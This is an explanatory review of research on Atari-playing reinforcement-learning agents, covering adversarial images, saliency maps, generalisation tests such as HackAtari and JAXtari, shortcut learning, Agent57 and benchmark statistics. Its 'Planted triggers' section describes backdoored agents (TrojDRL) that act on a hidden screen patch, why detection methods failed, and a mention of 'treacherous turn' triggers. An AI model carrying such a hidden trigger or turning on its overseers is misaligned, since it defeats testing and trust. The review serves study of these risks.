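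These results also differ in kind from those of Huang and colleagues. An agent that reacts to an invisible change in brightness is making a mistake a person would not make, but a person who saw a convincing picture of an empty road might also drive on. Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the true situation, the agent's policy and its defences, and can replace images in real time. Better vision alone may not protect an agent against such an attacker, and it may need another source of information.

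Defences against altered images are still incomplete. Some current work, including *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), aims to guarantee a minimum level of performance. Robustness to altered images may not carry over to changes in the environment itself. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, found that mainstream agents were vulnerable to such changes and that existing robust training methods may not suit them.

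### Planted triggers

The attacks above exploit weaknesses that arise in ordinary training, but someone who can interfere with training can also plant a weakness. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) trained agents that played six Atari games normally until a small patch appeared in a corner of the screen. They added the patch to a few training images and changed the corresponding rewards, so the agents learned a separate response to it.

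Altering 20,000 of 80 million training images, or 0.025%, was enough for an attacker to train agents to choose one particular action at least 99% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, one such agent lost a life after an average of 24 steps with the patch on screen, compared with 723 for a normal agent shown the same patch. Without the patch, the two lasted about equally long, 660 and 613 steps. An attacker who could change the images and rewards but not the agent's actions got similar results.

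Good scores in testing are therefore weak evidence that an agent has no hidden behaviour, because a tester is unlikely to try the right patch by chance. Methods for finding triggers in image classifiers were of limited help with agents. One recovered roughly the right patch when the trigger caused a single action, but failed when it caused random actions. Another looked for unusual patterns inside the network and failed, apparently because so few training images contained the patch.

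This work influenced TrojAI, a research programme on hidden triggers. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme's evaluation team moved from Atari to simpler environments that were easier to customise. The team had early successes there, but mixed results with triggers that involved several agents or a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well for a period and then starts to act differently.

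### Mapping what matters to a policy

Altered images can also help to explain an agent's choices. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small area of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's preferences changed. If I is the original frame, A a blurred copy and M a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades around it, the altered frame is

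I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The network gives each action a raw score, u, which it then converts into a probability. The importance, or saliency, of the blurred area is

S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Suppose blurring the ball changes the scores of three actions from 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1 to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The differences are 0.8, −0.4 and 0, so S is ½ (0.64 + 0.16), or 0.40. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction gives a saliency map, which the researchers overlaid on the game in colour.

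In Space Invaders, the maps suggested that a strong agent aimed at individual enemies instead of firing into crowds. Weak agents in Ms. Pac-Man seemed to follow the corridors but not the ghosts, so the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

They also tested the method on a known shortcut, a cue that works in the training game but is not part of the intended task. They added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed an expert's most likely action, and trained agents to predict the expert's choices. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. Both groups played at or above human level. The researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps showed that only the first group depended on the added pixels.

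The maps also helped non-experts. Among 31 students, the share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps, though a quarter still chose the agent that relied on the shortcut.

The conclusions are less secure when nobody knows in advance what the agent relies on. Blurring the approaching ball had little effect on a Pong agent that won over 95% of its games. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a memory, so it may have been using the ball's position in earlier frames. The saliency map would not reveal this.

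### Testing the explanations

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argued that researchers were drawing stronger conclusions from saliency maps than the maps could support. They collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers. Forty tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

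Part of the problem is that blurring creates images the game could never produce, and an agent's reaction to them may say little about how it normally plays. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can move objects or change the score. They turned three popular kinds of explanation into predictions and tested them with three types of saliency map:

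- In Breakout, a bright area around a gap in the bricks suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the gap. When they shifted the bricks sideways, it became weaker on one side and stronger on the other, and mirror images of the scene gave different patterns.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Changing the displayed score in four ways harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the maps stayed much the same. They therefore gave little indication of how the agent would behave.
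- Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were close, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Measurements over 1,000 frames found no consistent relationship with distance, and neither did moving the enemies.

Despite the Breakout result, the map may have been right. The agent may have depended on that part of the screen only when the gap was in a familiar place, in which case the error was in the general claim about tunnels. A saliency map can show that changing certain pixels changes an agent's output in a particular frame, but not what the pixels represent to the agent or whether it would react the same way elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using maps to suggest explanations, then testing those explanations with experiments on the game.

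Later work has tried to make saliency maps more systematic. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how saliency changes over the course of training, instead of interpreting selected frames. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a comparison of agents' maps with records of where people look when they play Atari. The maps became more like human attention as the agents learned. These methods make the maps easier to compare, but an agent could attend to the same place as a person for a different reason.

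In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) address the lack of a known answer to check explanations against. They point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in the experiment where they had planted the cue themselves. Maier and colleagues instead rebuilt the Atari console in a form that allows gradient calculations, so that researchers can find which parts of the memory or program affect a pixel and check the result against the known workings of the machine. The rebuilt console matches a reference emulator exactly, in both memory and screen image, on 64 games. So far, they have demonstrated the approach only on the path from the joystick to the screen. The console is also hand-designed, so an explanation method that works on it could still be wrong about a trained network.

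## From 2018: Testing agents on changed versions of their games

Saliency maps can suggest which parts of the screen affect an agent's choices, but not whether the agent could still play if the game changed. From 2018, researchers tested this by training agents on one version of a game, then having them play another. They call this zero-shot evaluation when the agent gets no training on the new version.

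### Game modes and difficulty settings

Many Atari games had several built-in versions. The player picked a mode, which might change the speed of objects or make some of them invisible, and a difficulty setting, which might add a handicap such as a wider spaceship that is easier to hit. The ALE supports both settings. It has 48 games with more than one combination of mode and difficulty, and 414 combinations in total.

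*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) used these versions to test how well DQN handles small changes to a game. Like the games themselves, the versions were not designed to test learning algorithms. The versions of a game are similar enough that a person could play them all with much the same strategy.

The researchers trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, with sticky actions, and then tested it on nine other versions. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each of the nine versions and recorded what a player would score by repeating the single best action. The table gives results for five of the nine.

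| Game and change | Default version | Same agent on the variant | Agent trained on the variant | One repeated action on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars vary their speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| H.E.R.O., starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, bricks invisible until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
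| Space Invaders, shields move sideways | 699 | 259 | 754 | 193 |

The first Freeway variant is the clearest case. The cars look the same as before, and a player can still succeed by moving up and avoiding them, but the agents' score fell by half. Agents trained on this variant did almost as well as agents trained and tested on the default version, so the variant isn't much harder to learn.

With heavier traffic, even agents trained on the variant scored only 4.8, because they so rarely found a reward to learn from. The single repeated action, which doesn't depend on what is on the screen, is therefore a better standard of comparison. It scored 5.0, far more than the agents trained on the default version.

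In H.E.R.O., the agents could reach at least level 3 of the default version. Level 5 adds few new game mechanics, so Farebrother and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised routes through the early levels instead of learning a strategy that works in any of them.

They also tested copies of the Freeway agents saved every 500,000 frames during training. In the two variants with heavier traffic, scores rose at first and later fell. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network keeps adapting to details of its training data that don't apply elsewhere. The other games didn't show this pattern clearly.

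### What regularisation recovered

Regularisation is a standard remedy for overfitting, but researchers had rarely used it with DQN. Farebrother and colleagues combined two forms of it. One adds a penalty for large weights to the error that training tries to reduce:

loss = squared error of the value estimates + (λ / 2) × (θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

The θs are the network's weights, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.0001, determines how much the penalty counts. The other form, dropout, switches off units at random at each training step so that the network can't depend on a few of them. The researchers switched off 5% of the units in the convolutional layers and 10% in the next layer.

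In agents given no further training, regularisation raised the score from 15.8 to 20.6 in Freeway with varying speeds and from 259 to 456 in Space Invaders with moving shields, but lowered it from 43.4 to 31.0 in Breakout with invisible bricks. In Freeway with heavier traffic, the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8, which is barely better than repeating one action. The researchers had chosen the strength of the regularisation by trying many settings on Freeway, so the Freeway results may be better than one should expect in a new game.

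Regularisation helped much more when the agents could continue learning. Farebrother and colleagues trained the agents on each variant for another 50 million frames, starting from the weights they had learned on the default version. In all nine variants, agents with regularised weights scored higher than agents with ordinary ones. In H.E.R.O. from level 5, the regularised agents averaged 4,105 and the others 497. In six of the nine variants, the regularised agents also beat agents that had trained on the variant for all 100 million frames. A network that fails a zero-shot test may therefore still have learned something useful about the game.

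Reusing the whole network worked better than keeping only its early layers, which process the image, and relearning the rest. The researchers suggest that part of the benefit in Freeway may arise because an agent already inclined to go up finds the rare rewards sooner.

### Changing one thing at a time

The built-in modes often change several things at once, so researchers can't tell from a low score which change caused it. The rewritten games in Toybox, from 2018, let them change one thing without altering the rest of the game. Atrey and colleagues, for example, changed only the displayed score in Amidar.

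Researchers have also built tests of this kind on ViZDoom. LevDoom, from 2022, changes the appearance and contents of Doom scenarios and sorts the modified versions by difficulty. Popular learning algorithms often failed on the modified versions and did worse at the harder levels. COOM, from 2023, has one agent learn a sequence of Doom tasks and measures how much it forgets of the earlier ones. Its developers found that existing methods for preventing this had clear limitations.

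### The paddle that gives away the ball

In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents learn to position their own paddle by looking at the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

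When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agent could no longer hit the ball. Saliency maps had not revealed this problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that understands the game.

This test is hard to interpret on its own, because a screen with a missing paddle is unlike anything the agent trained on. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it hits the ball, until the agent returns it. Each object looks normal, and only the relationship between the opponent's paddle and the ball has changed. Agents that had been winning easily lost most of the points in this version.

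The researchers found the shortcut with SCoBots, agents designed to be easy to inspect. A SCoBot first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour. It then calculates relations between objects, such as distance and speed. Finally, it picks an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those quantities. A person can read the tree, notice that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle, and remove that information before training the agent again.

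Delfosse and colleagues report that this corrected the problem in Pong. The method depends on a person recognising which information is misleading. Their agents also received the list of objects from the console's memory rather than from the image, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the method works when object recognition is unreliable.

### Overwriting the console's memory

The original source code of the Atari games isn't publicly available, so researchers can't edit the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the games by overwriting the console's memory while a game is running. Earlier work had identified which memory cells hold which information. In Freeway, for example, cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Setting the cells that control the cars' movement to the same value makes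 every car drive at the same speed.

Some changes take more investigation. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 50 has no effect, because the game replaces the new value at the next step without using it. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle. To make the opponent stand still, HackAtari keeps writing the paddle's old position back into memory while the ball is heading for the agent.

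HackAtari can make such changes at every step or only when a game starts, and it can replace the reward. The first version had 50 variations of 16 games. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 10 million frames and tested them on several variants. They also trained agents directly on the variants, which shows whether PPO can learn to play them.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variant | Trained and tested on the variant |
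|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing, player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, agents trained on the variant did about as well as agents in the original game. These variants aren't too hard for PPO, so the low scores in the middle column come from the agents' earlier training.

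In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, removing the dangers should make the games easier, and the few people who tried these versions scored much higher than before. But agents trained on these versions also scored zero. In Kangaroo, a player gets points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the baby kangaroo at the top of the level. Without monkeys, the remaining rewards are evidently too rare for PPO to find. A score of zero from an agent trained on the original game may therefore reflect poor exploration during training as well as poor generalisation.

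### People and agents on simpler games

When an agent scores lower in a harder mode, such as one with faster traffic, it may have learned the wrong thing, or the game may simply be harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrated on simplifications, which they define as changes that let people keep or improve their scores. They reasoned that if an agent had learned the skills a game requires, it should not get worse when the game becomes easier.

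By then HackAtari had grown to 224 variations of 33 games. The main comparison used 17 games with one to four changes each. The researchers tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels: DQN, three later methods based on it, PPO and DeepMind's IMPALA. Each had trained for 200 million frames on only the original games, with sticky actions. The researchers downloaded most of the agents from public collections and trained the PPO ones themselves.

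They also recruited people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies, to play 15 of the games with one change each. Each participant practiced a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and the variant for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to its appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after exclusions for reasons such as having stopped playing or having technical problems. This left about eight or nine people per game.

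To compare results across games, Blüml and colleagues calculated how much each player's advantage over random play changed:

performance change = (advantage on the variant − advantage on the original) / size of the advantage on the original

Random play in Pong scores about −20.6 with or without the change to the opponent. DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, which cut its advantage over random play by 86%, from 39.6 points to 5.6. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, which cut its advantage by 10%. People's scores also changed by three points, rising from −15.2 to −12.2, but their advantage grew by 55% because they had started only 5.4 points above random play. The percentages make improvements by weak players look large, so it helps to read them alongside the scores.

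| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | −15.2 to −12.2 | 19 to −15 | 9 to 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 17.7 to 35.8 | 27 to 0 | 33 to 35 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −2.8 to −0.9 | 92 to −2 | 94 to −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 8.4 to 10.3 | 123 to 4 | 303 to 76 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 460 to 2,431 | 9,669 to 19 | 6,244 to 0 |
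| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 to 287 | 4,173 to 475 | 11,514 to 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 to 674 | 4,232 to 602 | 3,652 to 631 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. Most agents lost a large part of their advantage in most games. IMPALA lost the least, but it still lost more than half of its advantage in 10 of the 15.

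In a version of Freeway where the cars don't move, DQN never got the chicken across. In Boxing, changing the player's colour made nearly perfect agents fight at about the level of random play. The agents' input is greyscale, so only the boxer's brightness changed for them.

Some scores fell only a little, and others rose. PPO's score in Space Invaders fell from 1,406 to 1,158 when the shields moved by three pixels and rose slightly when they moved by one. IMPALA also improved in Asterix, Freeway and Star Gunner.

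### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they respond to particular pixels, giving them information about objects might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several agents that received such information, all trained with PPO. Some received simplified images showing only where the objects were, while others, including SCoBots, received lists of objects and their positions.

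Changes of colour had little effect on most of these agents. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, an agent that received only object shapes scored 256, down from 259, while ordinary PPO fell from 391 to 4. Object shapes also helped in Pong when the opponent stood still. That agent won by 12 points on average, down from 19 in the original game.

The object-based agents still failed under many of the rule changes. None of them scored anything in Kangaroo without dangers or Seaquest without enemies. SCoBots did best overall, losing less than 30% of their advantage in nine of the 15 games. These comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, because some of the object-based agents had trained for only 40 million frames, a fifth as many as the others.

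An agent given a list of objects no longer has to recognise a ball by its colour, which removes one source of error, but it still has to learn what to do about the ball. If the list includes the opponent's paddle, the agent can take the same shortcut as it can with the screen, so Delfosse and colleagues had to remove that information from their Pong agents' input.

### Whether the failures show misaligned policies

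Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned misaligned policies, meaning that they chose the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence is strong in Pong, where the researchers identified a specific cue, changed its relationship to the ball, and saw the agents fail as they would if they relied on it. PPO can also learn the changed version, so difficulty doesn't explain the result.

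For many of the other games, the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. An agent that can't find its boxer after a change of colour has trouble recognising it, but its basis for moving and punching may have been sound. In Kangaroo, the HackAtari results show that PPO fails even when it trains without the dangers.

The agents' training also had no variety. In ordinary Pong, following the opponent's paddle earns the same reward as following the ball, as long as the agent still hits the ball. The training data therefore doesn't favour the strategy a person would choose, so the failure may have as much to do with the data as with the learning algorithm. Training against opponents that moved differently would have favoured learning about the ball.

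Unlike the agents, people already know before they begin that a parked car won't run anyone over and that a red boxer is still a boxer. The instructions may also have helped the participants, since the researchers' sample for Freeway included the fact that all cars are stopped, whereas the agents got no warning. And since everyone played the variant last, some of the improvement probably came from practice. A fairer test of the change itself would have given half of the participants the variant first.

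People did worse in the changed version of Ms. Pac-Man too. Their advantage over random play shrank by 37% in the new maze, compared with 87% for IMPALA. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had come to rely on a safe route that the new maze didn't have. The second explanation is a mild form of what the researchers found in the agents. It doesn't seem right to call the players misaligned for it, so a drop in score probably isn't enough to justify the word.

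The absolute scores also complicate the comparison, because the agents lost most of their advantage but ended up close to people with less than an hour of practice. In Pong with the still opponent, DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, while the participants lost by an average of 12.2. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, DQN, IMPALA and the participants all scored between 600 and 700.

IMPALA's average across the variants stayed above the human expert level, although the expert scores come from the original games. It is unclear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues point to its larger network in one place and to its training method in another. According to their appendix, the PPO agents used the same type of network. If so, the network can't be the whole explanation.

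Even so, a high score on one version of a game doesn't demonstrate general skill at it. The agents' original scores were a poor guide to how they would do after small changes, even just a new colour in Boxing and Breakout. Identifying which of several causes was responsible in each game takes a targeted experiment like the one in Pong, because the scores alone are not enough.

### Games with editable rules

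HackAtari works by overwriting the console's memory, so it can't change anything fixed in the game's program, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) solved this by rewriting 45 games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly. With a few lines of code, they can move the ladders, replace coconuts with larger fireballs, or turn a bonus into a penalty.

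JAXtari runs the games on the same graphics card as the agent's network, which avoids slow data transfers between the card and the main processor. On a benchmark of 15 games, it reached at least 1 million steps a second, compared with at most 360,000 for the ALE's own parallel version and 280,000 for EnvPool. A PPO agent that learns from pixels could finish 100 million steps, or 400 million frames, in 32 minutes on average, while an agent that received object lists needed eight minutes.

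A rewritten game may differ from the original in ways nobody notices. To look for such errors, the researchers had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and a second compare those rules with the new code. People then checked the results and played both versions side by side. In the new version of Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes, reversing the direction of the ice normally removes a block from the igloo, but not once the igloo is complete. The second model flagged this rule, which wasn't in the manual, and a person confirmed that the original game works the same way.

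The researchers also trained PPO on both versions of each game and found similar learning curves, which suggests that the rewritten games are about as hard to learn as the originals. But Delfosse and colleagues warn that timing, collisions and rare events may differ, and that an agent trained on one version can't be expected to play the other. Scores from JAXtari therefore aren't directly comparable with ALE scores. The researchers also ran their tests without sticky actions and ended training episodes when the agent lost a life, both against the recommendations of Machado and colleagues. JAXtari doesn't include the original modes and difficulty settings, so it can't be used to repeat the 2018 experiments with DQN.

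To test generalisation, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps and evaluated them on the ready-made changes. The agents did worse on most of the changes, sometimes when only the objects' appearance had changed, and improved on only a few. This extends the earlier findings to more kinds of change but doesn't independently confirm them, because several of the same researchers worked on HackAtari, the 2025 comparison with people and JAXtari.

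Some changes also alter the task itself. One version of Bank Heist takes away 500 points whenever the player destroys a police car with dynamite, and one version of Asteroids penalizes shooting. In a zero-shot test, an agent can't discover the new penalty because it isn't learning from the rewards. It will keep doing what used to earn points, and a person who hadn't been told would probably do the same. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend reporting changes of appearance, rules and reward separately, along with whether each makes the game easier or harder.

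JAXtari's speed also makes it practical to vary colours and rules throughout training, so that shortcuts such as relying on the opponent's paddle stop working consistently. Delfosse and colleagues propose this approach but have not yet reported testing it.

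## From 2020: Superhuman scores, limited practice and vision-language models as players

By the end of the 2010s, the best agents scored far above the human reference in most unmodified Atari games but still failed at a few. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game, reached a human-normalised score of 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture. Agent57, which DeepMind announced in March 2020, was the first agent to pass the human reference in all 57 games of the standard set.

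### A family of 32 policies

The games differ in how much exploration they need and how long they delay rewards. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates and gets a single reward at the end, based on total time plus five seconds for each missed gate. To improve, an agent has to connect that reward with a gate it missed long before. At the usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 choices away is worth almost nothing, while at 0.9999 it keeps 90% of its value.

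Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) report in *Agent57* that an earlier agent, R2D2, exceeded the human reference score in Skiing with a high discount factor of 0.9999, but that the same setting made its training very unstable across the full set of games.

Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies at once. Each has its own discount factor and its own weight β on a novelty bonus, which is larger for screens unlike those earlier in the episode and for screens that have been rare throughout training. Policy j values an action as

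Q(s, a, j) = Q_score(s, a, j) + β_j Q_novelty(s, a, j)

A greedy policy has a β of zero, so it pursues only points, and it usually has a high discount factor. The most exploratory policies have a large β and a low discount factor.

Agent57 uses separate networks to learn the two terms. Its predecessor, Never Give Up, used one network for both and failed when the two rewards differed greatly in size. In Surround, for example, trapping the opponent earns a point but resets the board, so an agent rewarded for novelty does better by continuing to wander. Never Give Up scored about as well as random play there, and separate networks brought the score close to the maximum.

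The agent must also decide which policy to use. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Many copies of the agent play in parallel, and each picks a policy at the start of an episode. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it favours policies that have scored well in its last 160 episodes and those it has rarely tried in that period. It ignores older episodes because the policies change as the network learns. In Skiing, the agent soon settled on a high discount factor. In Gravitar, it began with exploratory policies and later moved to greedier ones.

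Agent57 passed the human reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames each, or about two and a half years of continuous play. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or 41 years, which is 390 times as long as DQN trained in 2015. The reported scores are the highest averages reached during training, and Machado and colleagues had warned that reporting these biases results upwards.

Later agents needed far fewer frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that an agent called MEME averaged 41,049 in Alien after 200 million frames. Agent57 scored 3,094 after a billion frames, less than half the human reference score, though it reached 252,890 after 90 billion.

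### How good the human reference is

The human reference score for each game comes from one professional games tester, and other people would have set a different standard. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* gives 14.6 as the usual reference for Pong, but the expert in the 2013 DQN paper averaged −3.

The choice of human baseline can matter even between two DeepMind tables. In Boxing, the 2015 DQN paper lists the tester's score as 4.3 points, while the table that researchers now commonly use lists 12.1. Agent57's 99.9 points give a human-normalized score of about 2,380% with the first baseline and 830% with the second. In Skiing, by contrast, the tester played so well that a perfect run would score only 108%.

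*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* compared the tester with human world records, which exist for 58 of the ALE's games. On the usual scale, the records have a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Agent57's median is 1,933%, so it probably falls short of the record in many games. The two medians cover slightly different sets of games, however.

The 2019 paper also rescaled the scores so that the world record counts as 100%. On this scale, Rainbow, one of the strongest agents of the time, had a median score of 4.2% in its published results and beat the record in two games. When the researchers retrained Rainbow under the rules of Machado and colleagues, including sticky actions, its median fell to 2.6% and it beat the record in one game.

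Comparisons with world records are also biased, because many records took several hours of play and most papers stop an agent after 5 or 30 minutes. In Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. But removing the 30-minute limit raised Rainbow's median score relative to the records only from 2.6% to 2.8%, so playing time explains little of the gap between Rainbow and the record holders. In most Atari papers, "superhuman" means scoring higher than the tester, which is a much weaker claim than scoring higher than the best players.

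### Why averages can disagree

Researchers usually summarise an agent's scores across a set of games in one number, and which agent looks best can depend on how they calculate it. The table gives invented human-normalised scores for three agents.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Game 5 | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0% | 10% | 60% | 80% | 2,000% | **430%** | 60% | 50% | 50% |
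| Agent B | 0% | 5% | 120% | 130% | 145% | 80% | **120%** | 85% | 61% |
| Agent C | 80% | 90% | 100% | 110% | 120% | 100% | 100% | **100%** | **94%** |

Agent A has the highest mean because of one game. Agent B has the highest median, which doesn't reflect how badly it does in its two worst games. If those scores rose to 100%, the median would still be 120%.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. A quarter of five is not a whole number, so this example drops one score from each end. In practice, researchers pool the runs from all games, so 26 games with five runs each give 130 scores. The interquartile mean is less sensitive than the mean to an extreme score in one game, and it uses more of the data than the median. But it can also hide failures. If Agent C scored 0% in Game 1, its interquartile mean would not change.

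Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues emphasised the capped mean because it counts every score above 100% as 100%, so an agent can't make up for a failure with a huge score in another game. MuZero beat Agent57 on the mean (5,662% to 4,766%) and the median (2,381% to 1,933%), but Agent57 had a capped mean of 100% and MuZero 89.9%. Agent57 is therefore the better agent for someone who cares more about having no failures than about very high scores in most games.

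### Two hours of practice

Agents that need decades of play are of little use where practice is slow or expensive. The Atari 100k test, from 2019, allows an agent only 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. With a frame skip of four, that is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. The human expert in the 2013 DQN paper had about as much practice.

With so little training, scores vary a lot from run to run, because an agent that finds a reward early has more time to learn from it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that most published results on this test came from only three or five runs. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see how differently a published comparison might have turned out.

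Estimating the median score reliably took 50 to 100 runs. With five runs, the expected median of the algorithm SPR differed from its 100-run value by 3 percentage points, more than a third of its average lead over a rival. The apparent progress of another algorithm, CURL, came from how it was evaluated. Its developers had reported the best scores reached during training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results.

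Few groups can do 100 runs, since even five runs on more than 50 games with the full 200 million frames take over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics card. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which needs fewer runs, with a confidence interval. To calculate the interval, a program repeatedly draws a random set of runs from those available for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean. The middle 95% of these means form the interval, though it tends to be too narrow with only three runs. Some recent work follows this advice, including *From Observations to Events* (2026), which compares agents that learn a model of the game.

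#### More learning from each frame

An agent can make better use of limited practice by learning from each experience more often. DQN updates its network once every four choices, which would give 25,000 updates in this test. An agent called BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", makes up to eight updates per choice, or up to 800,000 in total. This repetition makes overfitting more likely, so BBF resets part of its network at intervals and penalises large weights. It also learns to predict its own internal summary of future screens, so it can learn even when it scores no points.

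Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, combined BBF with an ensemble of five networks that share their value estimates. The target for each network uses the average of all five:

target = r + γ max [ (q₁(s′, a′) + … + q₅(s′, a′)) / 5 ]

The action with the highest estimated value tends to be one whose value the network has overestimated. If the networks' errors were independent, averaging five networks' estimates would cut the typical error by 55%. Each network has its own store of experience to keep the errors from becoming too similar.

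| Agent | Weights | Interquartile mean | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 84% | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 72% | 14 |
| Ensemble of five | 195 million | 96% | 8 |

The computing times are multiples of BBF's. A single network about the same size as the ensemble did worse than ordinary BBF, so the improvement didn't come from size alone. The evidence that the ensemble beats BBF is weaker, since the ensemble did better in only 15 of the 26 games. The researchers also limited every agent to two updates per choice to save computing time, so they didn't compare the ensemble with BBF at its best.

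#### Practising in a learned game

An agent can also use its two hours to learn a world model and then practise mostly inside it, like the Doom agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in 2018. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) names TWM, IRIS and STORM among the successful examples. Such agents usually learn one game at a time. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) trained a single model for all 26 games and reports a human-normalised score of 110.4%, compared with 114.2% for its own run of STORM. These figures may not be interquartile means, so they don't show that either agent is better than the ensemble that scored 96%.

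Results for individual games are more revealing. The next table uses the usual human reference scores and scores from *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper named after a form of Q-learning that also learns to predict how the game changes. DreamerV3 practises in a world model.

| Game | Human reference | NASDAQ | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 12.1 | 75 (624%) | 82 (683%) |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 17 (53%) | 10 (29%) |
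| Freeway | 29.6 | 13 (44%) | 0 (0%) |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,183 (14%) | 1,118 (13%) |
| Bank Heist | 753 | 35 (3%) | 398 (52%) |

After two hours of practice, these agents are far better than the tester at Boxing and far worse at Alien. NASDAQ's 95% interval in Freeway is 0 to 25, so it probably never learned to cross the road in some of its five runs.

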